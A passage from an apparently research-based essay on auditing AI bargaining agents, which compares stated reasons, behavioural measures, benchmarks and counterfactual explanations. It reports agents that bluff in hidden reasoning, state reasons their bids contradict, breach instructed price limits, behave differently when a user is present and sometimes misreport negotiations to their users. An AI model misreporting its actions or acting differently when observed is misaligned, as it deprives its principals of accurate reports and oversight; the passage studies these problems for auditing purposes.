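| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Perceived correctness rose by at least 7.7% for all five models, and accuracy in predicting goals rose by at least 23% for four of them. These are relative increases on a small test. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, which is three more correct answers out of 22.

Predictions of the next manoeuvre, the task closest to predicting an offer, got worse for three models. Claude predicted the manoeuvre correctly 53% of the time with no explanation, and slightly less often with the AXIS explanations from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. There were so few questions that these differences could easily be due to chance.

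The correctness scores also favour AXIS for a reason unrelated to its simulations. A model using AXIS usually wrote several provisional explanations, and the table reports only the one that Claude rated highest for correctness and general quality, while the model alone got one attempt. Picking the best of several attempts would raise the score somewhat even if the simulations were useless. The goal predictions are better evidence because they were not used directly to choose the explanation.

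A language model may also be a poor substitute for a manager when judging explanations. Gyevnár and colleagues found that Claude often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may consider unnecessary. They leave a study with human readers to future work. Such studies are feasible, since *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested its summaries with 20 people and its answers to questions with 21.

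An outside explainer has also been tried on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate to form alliances and often break them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to write hypotheses about agents trained on the game. Three experts rated 54 hypotheses, 14 of them from the language model, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the language model's hypotheses highly, probably because these described strategies that unfold over many moves. But the experts judged whether each hypothesis was clear and worth exploring, not whether it was true. They also knew far more about the game than most managers know about an agent's strategy.

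### A negotiator that writes its own reasons

A negotiating agent that is a language model can write a reason for every offer it makes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained such an agent, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, to buy consumer products. It practised on 802 products against an untrained copy of the same model acting as the seller.

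Each of the buyer's messages has three parts. The buyer first writes its reasoning, which the software removes before the seller sees the message. It then writes the words addressed to the seller and a formal action, such as a bid of $35, an acceptance or a decision to quit. A principal who can read all three parts therefore has a reason for every bid and can compare it with what the agent told the seller.

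In one negotiation, the agent had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. It opened at $10, raised its bid to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted. But in its hidden reasoning for the last bid, the agent described $35 as still viable, so the principal can see that it was bluffing, which an auditor might want to know.

Other parts of the reasoning are less reliable. The agent described $30 as "well above their cost" without having access to the seller's cost, though the guess was right (the cost was $23.24). A turn earlier, it had planned to try $28 if the seller rejected $25, but it then bid $30. People change their plans too, and the seller had raised its price in the meantime, but a principal who relied on the stated plan would have predicted the wrong bid.

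### What the reward measures

For a completed deal at price *P*, the reward is

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|,

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. The result cannot go above 1 or below −1. If the parties make no deal, the reward is 0. A bid above the budget, or a message in the wrong format, ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

Suppose the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $35. A deal at $38 earns the buyer 12/15, or 0.8, and a deal at $42 earns 8/15, or about 0.53. If the seller's cost were $55 instead, no price would suit both sides. Buying at $55 would earn −1, so the buyer would do better to walk away and earn 0.

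The reward depends on the price, the two private limits and the format of the message. The format rule requires the agent to write some reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that reasoning is true. An agent might bid $38 after writing "I should leave room to come up", or after writing "The seller has just conceded, so I can push". If the negotiation then continues in the same way, the agent earns the same reward in both cases.

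Training nevertheless changes the reasoning. In each iteration, the agent negotiated over 64 products, eight times each. The algorithm compared the eight results for each product and made the text from the better negotiations, including the reasoning, more probable. It therefore reinforced reasoning that accompanied good prices, whether or not that reasoning was accurate. Liu and colleagues also set the usual penalty for departing from the original model to zero, so the agent's way of writing could change freely.

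The three-part format makes the agent's bid verifiable, since software can compare a price with a budget. Liu and colleagues say the format makes the agent's intent verifiable, but the hidden reasoning is still a claim that would have to be tested separately.

### Four phases of training

Liu and colleagues divide the agent's 60 training iterations into four phases. The untrained model tended to open close to its budget. During the first 12 iterations, the agent learned that low opening bids could bring better prices, and its opening bids fell sharply. Between iterations 12 and 20, they were so low that sellers often walked away, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal reached its lowest point. From iteration 20 to 30, the agent raised its opening bids slightly and closed more deals. After that, its opening bids fell again, but it still reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations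 where one was possible.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of the last phase to more persuasive language. That is plausible, but the negotiations also became longer, which may have led some sellers to give in.

The agent earned an average reward of 0.77 on 128 products not used in training, compared with 0.01 for the untrained model and 0.40 for the next-best model tested, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It bid above its budget in 0.10% of negotiations, down from 10.35%.

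Liu and colleagues identified the phases by measuring opening bids, deals and the length of negotiations. They quoted the agent's reasoning only to illustrate particular negotiations. A principal who wants to know how the agent bargains in general would learn more from those measurements than from its reasons for any single bid.

### Reasons written before the bid

Those who trust stated reasons can reply that the reasons can be truthful even if the reward has no term for truth. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so the reasoning an agent writes before its bid can influence the bid. In the cologne negotiation, the agent wrote that it would open at $10 and then did so. If such planning helps the agent get good prices, training should tend to preserve the link between its reasoning and its bids.

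There is some evidence that reasoning affects bargaining. Liu and colleagues tested five untrained models with their extended reasoning switched on and off:

| Model | Average reward with extended reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Four of the five models did better with extended reasoning. But in both conditions, every model was instructed to write a short thought before each move, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons a principal would read.

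Reasoning can also influence a bid without accurately explaining it. In another negotiation over the cologne, the untrained model wrote that the seller's $60 price was "still within my budget ($56)", which is false. Its next bid was $56, which did respect the budget, so the bid did not follow consistently from the stated reason. To find out how much the reasoning matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the bid changes.

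The argument also applies only to text written before the offer. If the manager asks the next morning why the agent offered $30, the agent will write a new explanation, which cannot have influenced the offer. A firm that wants to use stated reasons as evidence should therefore keep the original reasoning.

### Adding the missing term to the reward

Developers could instead reward a model for describing its own behaviour accurately. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model how it handles a certain kind of request, and also give it a request of that kind. The model answers each without seeing its answer to the other, and the reward is higher when the description fits the behaviour. Developers can use this reward to correct the description, the behaviour or both.

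One experiment shows why the extra reward may be necessary. The researchers trained a model to imitate flips of biased coins. When it had seen only a coin's flips, the model could produce roughly the right share of heads but could not reliably state that share. A negotiating agent could similarly follow a bidding rule it cannot report. With the extra reward, the model's stated figures came much closer to its behaviour, even for coins it had not practised describing.

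The other experiment was about requests that a model might refuse, such as requests for hate speech. A separate auditor model that read the descriptions could predict refusals with 36% accuracy before training on descriptions and 92% after. Neither experiment involved negotiation.

The developer of a bargaining agent could ask it "When do you offer $38?" and score the answer by how well it predicts the agent's offers in other negotiations. Offers would be easier to score than refusals, because software can compare prices directly, whereas Pres and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether a response fitted a description. But a description, like a fitted tree, could wrongly name the budget as the cause and still predict most offers, if large budgets usually came with plenty of time. To catch this error, the developer would have to test the description on negotiations with large budgets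 and little time, where it would predict the wrong offer.

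## The case for testing behaviour instead of reading explanations

A developer who tests an agent's description of itself learns how the agent behaves, so sceptics about explanation would report that behaviour and drop the description. An auditor of a purchasing agent wants to know how low it opens, how many deals it loses, whether it overspends and whether it treats some suppliers worse than others. The auditor can answer all of these questions by counting and averaging over many negotiations, without knowing why the agent made an offer.

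Reading an agent's reasons can also make it seem a better negotiator than it is. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told language models what the other side wanted. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final terms.

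### Measures that need only the record

Most of the measures below come from Bergemann and colleagues, who computed them for 15,000 negotiations between language models. The buyer's budget is *b*, and its bid in round *t* is *pₜ*. In the first three rows, a buyer with a budget of $50 bids $38, $38, $38 and then $42.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening offer relative to budget | (*b* − *p*₁) / *b* | 12/50 = 0.24 |
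| Concession per round | (*pₜ*₊₁ − *pₜ*) / (*b* − *pₜ*) | Last step: 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Rigidity | Repeated bids / chances to raise the bid | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Deal rate | Deals / negotiations | 800 of 1,000 = 80% |
| Breach rate | Deals outside the agent's limit / negotiations | 3 of 1,000 = 0.3% |

The deal rate means little unless the auditor separates negotiations in which a deal was possible from those in which it was not. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 negotiations had a price acceptable to both sides. An agent that closes exactly those 800 has a deal rate of 80%, but so does an agent that closes 780 of them and makes 20 other deals that at least one side should have refused. The auditor can only separate them by knowing both sides' limits, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible with real suppliers.

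The breach rate depends heavily on the opponent. When no acceptable price existed, GPT-4.1 as seller agreed to sell at a loss in 2.3% of negotiations on average, but in 11.5% of those against o3, a more aggressive buyer. An auditor who tested it only against gentle buyers would have thought it much safer than it was.

Outcomes alone also don't always show how an agent bargains. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people while negotiating very differently. People tended towards fair exchanges, whereas the models made concessions to win acceptance. A sceptic therefore has reason to measure concessions as well as surplus.

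### Changing one fact, many times

To find out whether a particular fact affects the agent's offers, an auditor can run a paired test. The auditor takes *n* states, makes a copy of each with one fact changed, and averages the difference in the agent's offers:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ [*π*(*sᵢ*′) − *π*(*sᵢ*)].

Each pair is a state counterfactual. A paired test measures the effect of a given change across a population of states, whereas the methods described earlier start from one offer and search for a change that would alter it.

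Suppose the auditor tests the agent that made the $38 offer in 1,000 states, 700 of which have at least four rounds left. Raising the seller's last concession from $1 to $3 lowers the offer by $4 in those 700 states and has no effect in the other 300, so *D* is −$2.80. No seller is offered $2.80 less, so an auditor should look at the differences within groups of states as well as the average.

Supporters of counterfactual statements and sceptics would both accept these numbers but report them differently. A supporter would tell the manager that the agent bid $38 because the seller had just conceded $3 with plenty of time left. A sceptic would report that larger early concessions lower the agent's bids by $4, and ask whether the firm wants to treat suppliers that way. The sceptic can recommend a change without making any claim about the agent's reasons.

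The auditor could also change the counterparty's apparent identity by running the same negotiation with the seller's messages signed by different names. One pair of runs is not enough, because a language model's bids vary from run to run. If bids typically vary by about $3 around their average, 200 runs under each name give the difference in average bids a standard error of about 30 cents. A gap of 90 cents would then be unlikely to arise by chance, while a gap of 20 cents could easily be noise.

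Published tests of this kind have mostly changed the user's identity instead. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined the negotiation advice of four families of language models. Its first study used 6,000 open-ended questions that varied the user's stated gender, age and occupation while keeping qualifications the same. The second study was preregistered and used 80,000 questions and a ranking task. It signalled gender through several male and female names so that the result would not depend on one name. Both studies tested advice, but a test of offers could copy this design.

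*EconEvals* (2025) tested how patient six models' choices were, using 36 different user names. It found no significant difference by race in any model. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's, a statistically significant difference. But with twelve comparisons, two for each model, one such result could well be due to chance.

An auditor who cannot run the agent has to work from its logs, which is riskier. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues that the regression methods now used to audit deterministic pricing algorithms are invalid, so they can miss a disparity or get its size wrong. A paired test of a deterministic bidder avoids this problem because the auditor observes the difference in each pair directly.

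The three larger studies below tested general-purpose language models, not agents trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate. The studies' measures would work equally well for trained agents, including numerical bidders, because they require only offers and outcomes.

### TERMS-Bench: an opponent with known rules

When two language models negotiate, either one may be responsible for a poor result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which every agent faces the same simulated counterparty. A program with fixed rules sets the counterparty's prices and decides when it accepts or leaves, and a language model only puts those decisions into words.

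Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. The negotiations covered three kinds of situation (an ordinary negotiation, an unusually hurried counterparty, and one in which no deal was possible) and six kinds of counterparty. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple programs that conceded a fixed share of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Some of the results were:

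| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus when it closed | Share of surplus overall | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.00% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.00% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.00% |
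| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.00% |

An agent's overall share of the surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its share in completed deals. Doubao closed more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but took much less of the surplus in each. GLM-5.1 got the best terms when it closed, but it sometimes broke a rule, for instance by crossing its own price limit. A principal can compare these agents on deal rate, terms and rule-breaking without reading their reasoning.

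TERMS-Bench also tests the effect of language by comparing versions in which the counterparty's messages gave informative hints about its attitude with matching versions in which they did not. All 13 models earned a smaller share of the surplus with the hints, by between 0.009 and 0.063, although the difference was statistically clear for only nine of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. That is plausible, but other causes could produce the same difference in surplus.

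Other tests came closer to identifying a cause by giving the agents extra information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from exact probabilities for the counterparty's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. But when it was given the actual values, it did better than a reference strategy that Zhang and colleagues had computed for the game. Neither the probabilities nor the actual values helped GPT-4o-mini much, so its main problem was apparently not a lack of information.

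The agents' bargaining styles were stable across the six kinds of counterparty, which suggests that an auditor can learn something lasting about an agent by testing it. The ranking of eleven models also stayed similar when the researchers replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon products (rank correlation 0.90). But the counterparty followed the same rules in both versions, so neither result shows that the styles would be stable with real suppliers.

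### Haggling over a house

Agents can also be judged against people. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used data from an earlier experiment in which people bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay at most $235,000 and the seller would take no less than $225,000. Four small OpenAI models then each played the same game 100 times against a copy of themselves.

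In free conversation, people settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer everything. The other two models settled at $226,300 and $228,500.

To measure rigidity, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), to each side's offers. The larger *a* is, the more abruptly the offers move. With *T* rounds, their index is

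CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*).

If *a* is 1 and there are six rounds, the index is 0.78, which describes a negotiator who concedes in one short burst and otherwise holds firm. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini buyers 0.008. An auditor should treat these figures with caution, because Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the share of turns without a concession, which is a different quantity. When *a* is 0.2, the formula gives −0.10, and a share can't be negative. The negotiations also lasted only about five or six turns, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four settings. Counting repeated bids, as in the table of measures, is cruder but harder to get wrong.

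Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts so that one or both sides were in a strong or weak position. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000 in both cases. For o4-mini, the price rose from $226,300 with a strong seller to $235,000 with a weak one, although one would expect a strong seller to get the higher price. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models mostly ignored bargaining power.

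A difference between the printed seller prompts might by itself explain why o4-mini got more as a weak seller. In the weak seller's prompt, the "preferred price remains $240,000", while the strong seller's prompt gives no preferred price beyond the asking price. Both printed buyer prompts also give $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that kept returning to $225,000 may simply have been following instructions. A paired test can isolate the effect of one fact only if the prompts differ in that fact alone, and these seller prompts differ in more than one.

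Shah and colleagues also claim that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is weak because they tested only four small models from one company, and the wide spread of scores in TERMS-Bench counts against the claim.

### Comparing agents with an equilibrium

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared agents' behaviour with what theory predicts for rational bargainers. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low. The benchmark is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, given what each can infer from the other's offers.

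Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main trials, where each model bargained with itself, they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint surplus. But they needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 rounds in equilibrium.

Both sides had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. In negotiations between the weakest models from each company, at least one side accepted such a contract 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest models. Most of the breaches came from two older models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Liang and Xu note that an agent might have miscalculated, failed to check or ignored the instruction, but that the principal loses money in each case. An automatic profit check before signing would catch the bad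 contract in all three cases, so a firm can install one without knowing the cause.

The division of the surplus varied by provider. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. When the strongest models from Google and Alibaba faced each other, the buyer got 79.0% if Alibaba's model was selling and 61.2% if Google's was. Liang and Xu acknowledge that they cannot identify the causes of these differences with their study's design. A firm choosing a provider can still use the results, at least until the provider updates its model.

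The study also varied how much each side lost through delay. When the buyer lost much more than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but the buyer's actual share was 40.2%. When the seller lost much more, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91% and the actual share was 70.9%. The agents therefore responded in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split than in equilibrium. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to these losses, but all the factors in their analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation.

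### One disputed offer, and the facts nobody varied

Averages will not satisfy a supplier who complains about the $38 offer it received. The auditor may know that the agent lowers its bids after large early concessions and still not know whether that happened here. The sceptic can rerun the disputed negotiation with one fact changed at a time, but supporters of counterfactual statements recommend the same test. For a single offer, then, the two sides disagree mostly about whether the auditor may use the word "because" when reporting the result.

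Conditions that nobody thought to vary are a harder problem for the sceptic. An auditor who changed only the budget and the seller's name in ten thousand negotiations would find no effect on the example agent's offers and might declare it fair. These tests would not show how the agent treats generous sellers. Changing one fact at a time can also miss combinations. If every test started with three rounds left, changing the concession would have no effect either.

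Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied one such neglected condition in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. Most tests of negotiating agents give the agent written instructions and leave it alone. Pan and colleagues compared such tests with negotiations in which the agent could consult its user, played by another language model. Across 11,200 runs with seven games and eight general-purpose models, agents with a user opened more aggressively on average, conceded in smaller steps and earned 13.7% more. The extra earnings disappeared when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", so they seem to have come from what the user said. Pan and colleagues do not claim to fully explain the change in behaviour. Agents also sometimes misreported the negotiation to their users, which measures of outcomes did not detect. If a firm tested its agent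 alone and then let managers talk to it, the tests would not cover the conditions in which the agent was used.

An untested explanation can still help with this problem because it can help an auditor decide what to test, though sceptics are right not to trust it. If nobody has tested whether the seller's concession matters, an explanation deserves no trust whether it mentions the concession or leaves it out. A numerical bidder with three inputs has few facts to vary, but no auditor can change every sentence in a language model's conversations. If the agent writes that it bid low because the seller sounded anxious, the auditor can rewrite the seller's message in a calm tone and run the negotiation again.

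## Do counterfactuals and trees describe the policy that made the offer?

An auditor who uses an explanation to answer a supplier's complaint needs it to be faithful to the policy, though a false one does little harm if the auditor only uses it to decide what to test. It is reasonable to expect counterfactual statements and decision trees to be faithful, because people produce them by running the policy and recording what it does. But either can look accurate overall and still mislead about the disputed offer.

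### A high average can hide the disputed case

The one-question tree for the example agent, which asks only about the time left, agrees with the policy in 96% of test states, but all its errors are of one kind:

| Rounds left | Seller's last concession | States | Policy | Tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more | $2 or more | 660 | $38 | $38 | 100% |
| Four or more | Less than $2 | 40 | $42 | $38 | 0% |
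| Fewer than four | Any | 300 | $42 | $42 | 100% |

Suppose the supplier who received the $38 offer complains that a rival, who had conceded only $1 at the same stage, was offered $42. The tree predicts $38 for both, so an auditor who trusted it might attribute the rival's offer to an error in the log. The tree correctly predicts the complaining supplier's offer, but its reason, "because at least four rounds were left", omits the concession, which is what the complaint is about.

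Fitting a small tree tends to produce errors like this because the tree has only a few questions. The algorithm first chooses the ones that remove the most disagreement, so a question that helps with only 4% of states comes last.

The obvious reply is to report fidelity for the class of states in dispute, which here would be 0%. Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out states, enough to report it separately for many classes. Estimates for small classes are less certain, however. If a tree matches the policy in all of 40 states, the true rate of disagreement in that class could still be about 7%. With 1,000 states and no disagreement, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%, and an auditor who can run the policy can generate that many states.

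But the auditor has to think of the right class. Breaking the results down by time left would give 94% and 100%, which would not look alarming. It is safer to collect the disagreements and look for what they have in common, or to fit a second small tree that predicts where the first one fails. In the example, either method would immediately identify slow-conceding sellers.

Looser definitions of fidelity make the average even less informative. Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid tree chose the network's top-ranked move in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. The second figure may reassure a grid operator with many switches to choose from, but when a bidder has only two possible offers, any tree would score 100% on a top-two measure.

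Average fidelity also doesn't measure how much the errors matter. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple model with a fidelity of 82.9% played the video game Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a tree with a fidelity of 54.7% played Road Runner, another video game, very well.

One could also fit a tree to the disputed negotiation alone. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* builds its trees outward from a single starting state. The tree matched the policy perfectly in a grid world where every move worked as intended, and the results suggest the method suits tasks with little randomness. A seller's replies are hard to predict, so a local tree for bargaining would have to be very short or have many branches.

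### When the policy rolls dice

Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy that gives each move a probability and then draws one at random. Imagine a smoother version of the example agent that behaves as follows when six rounds are left:

| Seller's last concession | Chance of offering $38 | Chance of offering $42 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | 90% |
| $1 | 30% | 70% |
| $2 | 60% | 40% |
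| $3 | 90% | 10% |

"It would have offered $42 if the seller had conceded $1" is now right only 70% of the time. The agent might also have offered $42 with nothing changed. No single concession flips the offer, so a faithful statement has to give probabilities:

> If the seller had conceded $1 instead of $3, the chance of a $42 offer would have been 70% instead of 10%.

A firm can get a definite answer about a past offer if it logged the random draw behind it. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and offers $38 if the number is below the listed probability. With a draw of 0.2, the agent would still have offered $38 after a $1 concession. With a draw of 0.7, it would have switched to $42 after a $2 concession. Two suppliers in identical positions can therefore have different flip points under the same policy, and an auditor investigating unequal treatment should know that the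 difference came from chance.

Trees have a related problem. Where the agent offers $38 in 60% of cases, a tree with one offer per leaf can match at most 60% of its actual bids. Dmitruka and Freivalds avoided this limit by comparing their tree with the network's preferred move, but they fitted the tree to three random draws per state. They suspect these inconsistent examples are why even a forest of 100 trees matched the preferred move only 63.3% of the time. Leaves that hold probabilities would better describe an agent that randomizes its offers.

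### Several true answers, and someone to choose among them

Even when the policy never randomises, the $38 offer has two correct state counterfactuals. It would have been $42 if the supplier had conceded only $1, and also if three rounds had been left. A supplier told the first will feel punished for generosity, while one told the second will probably blame bad timing. Whoever chooses between them therefore influences who gets the blame, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, write of the "unchecked power" that such explanations give to decision makers.

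Reporting the nearest counterfactual sounds like a neutral rule, but the result depends on the units:

| One step of concession | Steps until the concession flips the offer | Steps until the time left flips it | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | 3 | Concession |
| 50 cents | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 25 cents | 5 | 3 | Time left |

A vendor can keep generous sellers out of an explanation by measuring prices in quarters, and can also change the explanation by switching algorithms. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for a single loan applicant, and they vary widely.

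Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor could catch this kind of selection. They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. In their experiment, a provider explained a classifier's decisions about people in a standard data set. For each person, it generated ten counterfactuals by changing the random seed and secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status.

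An auditor who reran the code could tell when the provider falsely claimed to choose the counterfactual at the smallest distance. A false claim to choose the one with the fewest changes was harder to detect, because many counterfactuals tie on the number of changes and the provider can pick a convenient one among them. The explanations for the first ten people did not expose this claim, but eight of those for the first hundred did.

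Quality measures did not help much either. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, a search that excluded the sensitive features found explanations with fewer changes than an unrestricted search. Rerunning the provider's code can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but cannot show whether the provider tried and discarded others.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the seeds and the ranking criterion. For a purchasing agent, the firm and its auditor could agree on units and a distance measure before any supplier complains. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) suggests giving people a varied set of counterfactuals, since the closest may not be the most helpful. Such a set is easy to provide when there are two conditions.

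Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search for all of the nearest counterfactuals. Their program starts from the disputed state and queries the policy in every state one step away. It continues outward from states where the move stays the same, and stops at states where the move changes, which it records. The output is a connected region of states in which the agent makes the same move, along with the recorded states at its edge.

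In the original example, the agent can have 1 to 10 rounds left, whole-dollar concessions from $0 to $10 and budgets from $40 to $60. The region around the $38 offer contains 7 × 9 × 21, or 1,323 states. It includes every budget in the range, so no budget in that range would have changed the offer. The auditor should read the region's whole edge, because the list of nearest counterfactuals would still contain only the concession.

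The region's size also shows how much the situation can change before the agent acts differently. In a simulated taxi task, a trained agent kept steering south in 125 connected states. A half-trained agent drove the wrong way in the same situation, and its region contained only one state, so any small change would have altered its move. The method assumes a policy that never randomises and needs a short list of inputs, so it suits simple numerical bidders but not language models.

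*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no explanation is uniquely correct, so a provider whose interests oppose the reader's can find one that nobody can contest. This warning is fair for an agent with three hundred inputs but seems too pessimistic for one with three, because an auditor can map that agent's behaviour completely.

### Situations that cannot arise

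Suppose the agent's state records the seller's previous price of $47, the current price of $44 and the concession of $3. If a counterfactual search lowers the concession to $1 but leaves both prices unchanged, the resulting state is impossible. The network will still return an offer, but its training included no such states, so the offer may be no guide to its normal behaviour.

The auditor can fix this by changing linked quantities together, for instance by having the seller come down from $45 to $44. That also changes the previous price, so the auditor needs another run, perhaps with a drop from $47 to $46. If the agent offers $42 both times, the smaller concession is the likely cause.

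*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* provides the most direct comparison of methods on this point. It uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to move bicycles among five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The state has 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. The study compares GANterfactual-RL, which generates altered states, with three versions of RACCER, which look for states the agent can reach. The original RACCER uses a tree search. RACCER-Advance searches future moves with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates, and RACCER-Rewind applies the same algorithm to past moves.

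| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a counterfactual | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Counterfactual obeyed the capacity rules | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Preparation | More than half a day | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under a millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |

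Nearly one in five of the states that GANterfactual-RL generated was impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. A supplier who received such an explanation would be right to reject it. The RACCER versions avoid this problem but take longer to produce an explanation. A manager might accept the wait, but it might be too long for a live negotiation.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted any change in the agent's move as a success, whereas the manager in the example wants to know about $42 in particular. They also selected 100 of 306 states, those in which the best and worst moves differed most in value. On a separate measure of closeness the four methods were almost level. (The text ranks RACCER slightly ahead, but the printed figures put it last.)

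A bigger worry is that the counterfactuals change so many features. Even RACCER altered about 12 of the 38, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. Managers won't want an explanation with 12 conditions, and some of the 12 probably had no effect on the move. Reachable states tend to differ in many ways because prices move, offers accumulate and the deadline gets closer while the agent is reaching them. Changing only one feature isolates a cause but might produce an impossible state. An auditor could combine the two approaches by starting from a reachable counterfactual and undoing its changes one at a time where the rules allow. The auditor would keep the changes that return the offer to $38 when undone.

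The study involves no human readers and no negotiation, and none of its measures shows whether a counterfactual identified the features that drove the agent's decision.

### What the seller would have done

Action counterfactuals depend on something outside the policy. The rollouts valued the $38 offer at 8.0 and the $42 offer at 7.6, on the assumption that 80% of negotiations end in a deal after a $38 offer. If the true figure is 70%, and the average price stays at $40, the value is

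*Q*($38) = 0.70 × (50 − 40) = 7.0,

and "it offered $38 because that earns more" is false, although the policy has not changed at all. The two offers are equally good at a deal rate of 76%.

The firm may not be able to learn the true rates from its records. The example agent always offers $38 in these states, so its log doesn't show what happens after an offer of $42. An agent that randomises its offers provides better evidence. If it offered $42 in 5% of 660 such states, the log would contain 33 examples.

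Running more simulations reduces only the error due to chance. With 100 rollouts of each offer, the difference in value has a standard error of about 47 cents, which is more than the 40-cent difference itself. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 5 cents, but the estimate will still be wrong if the simulated seller is too patient.

It is better to use several opponent models and report the range:

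> Against the simulated sellers we tried, offering $38 earned between 60 cents less and 40 cents more than offering $42.

A manager may find this unsatisfying, but it correctly shows that the case for $38 depends on how patient the seller is. The range is reliable only if the sellers are well chosen, so they should include some who walk away easily.

Questions about one particular seller are harder still. Suppose 20% of sellers walk away after a $38 offer and 5% after a $42 offer, and we want to know whether a seller who walked away after $38 would have accepted $42. If the 5% all belong to the 20%, a quarter of the sellers who left after $38 would also have left after $42, so the probability that this seller would have accepted is 75%. If the two groups do not overlap, the probability is 100%. Both cases fit the same percentages, so even knowing the percentages exactly gives only a range.

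The range widens if the percentages are uncertain. If the first could be as low as 15% and the second as high as 8%, up to 53% of the sellers who left might have left anyway, so the range becomes 47% to 100%.

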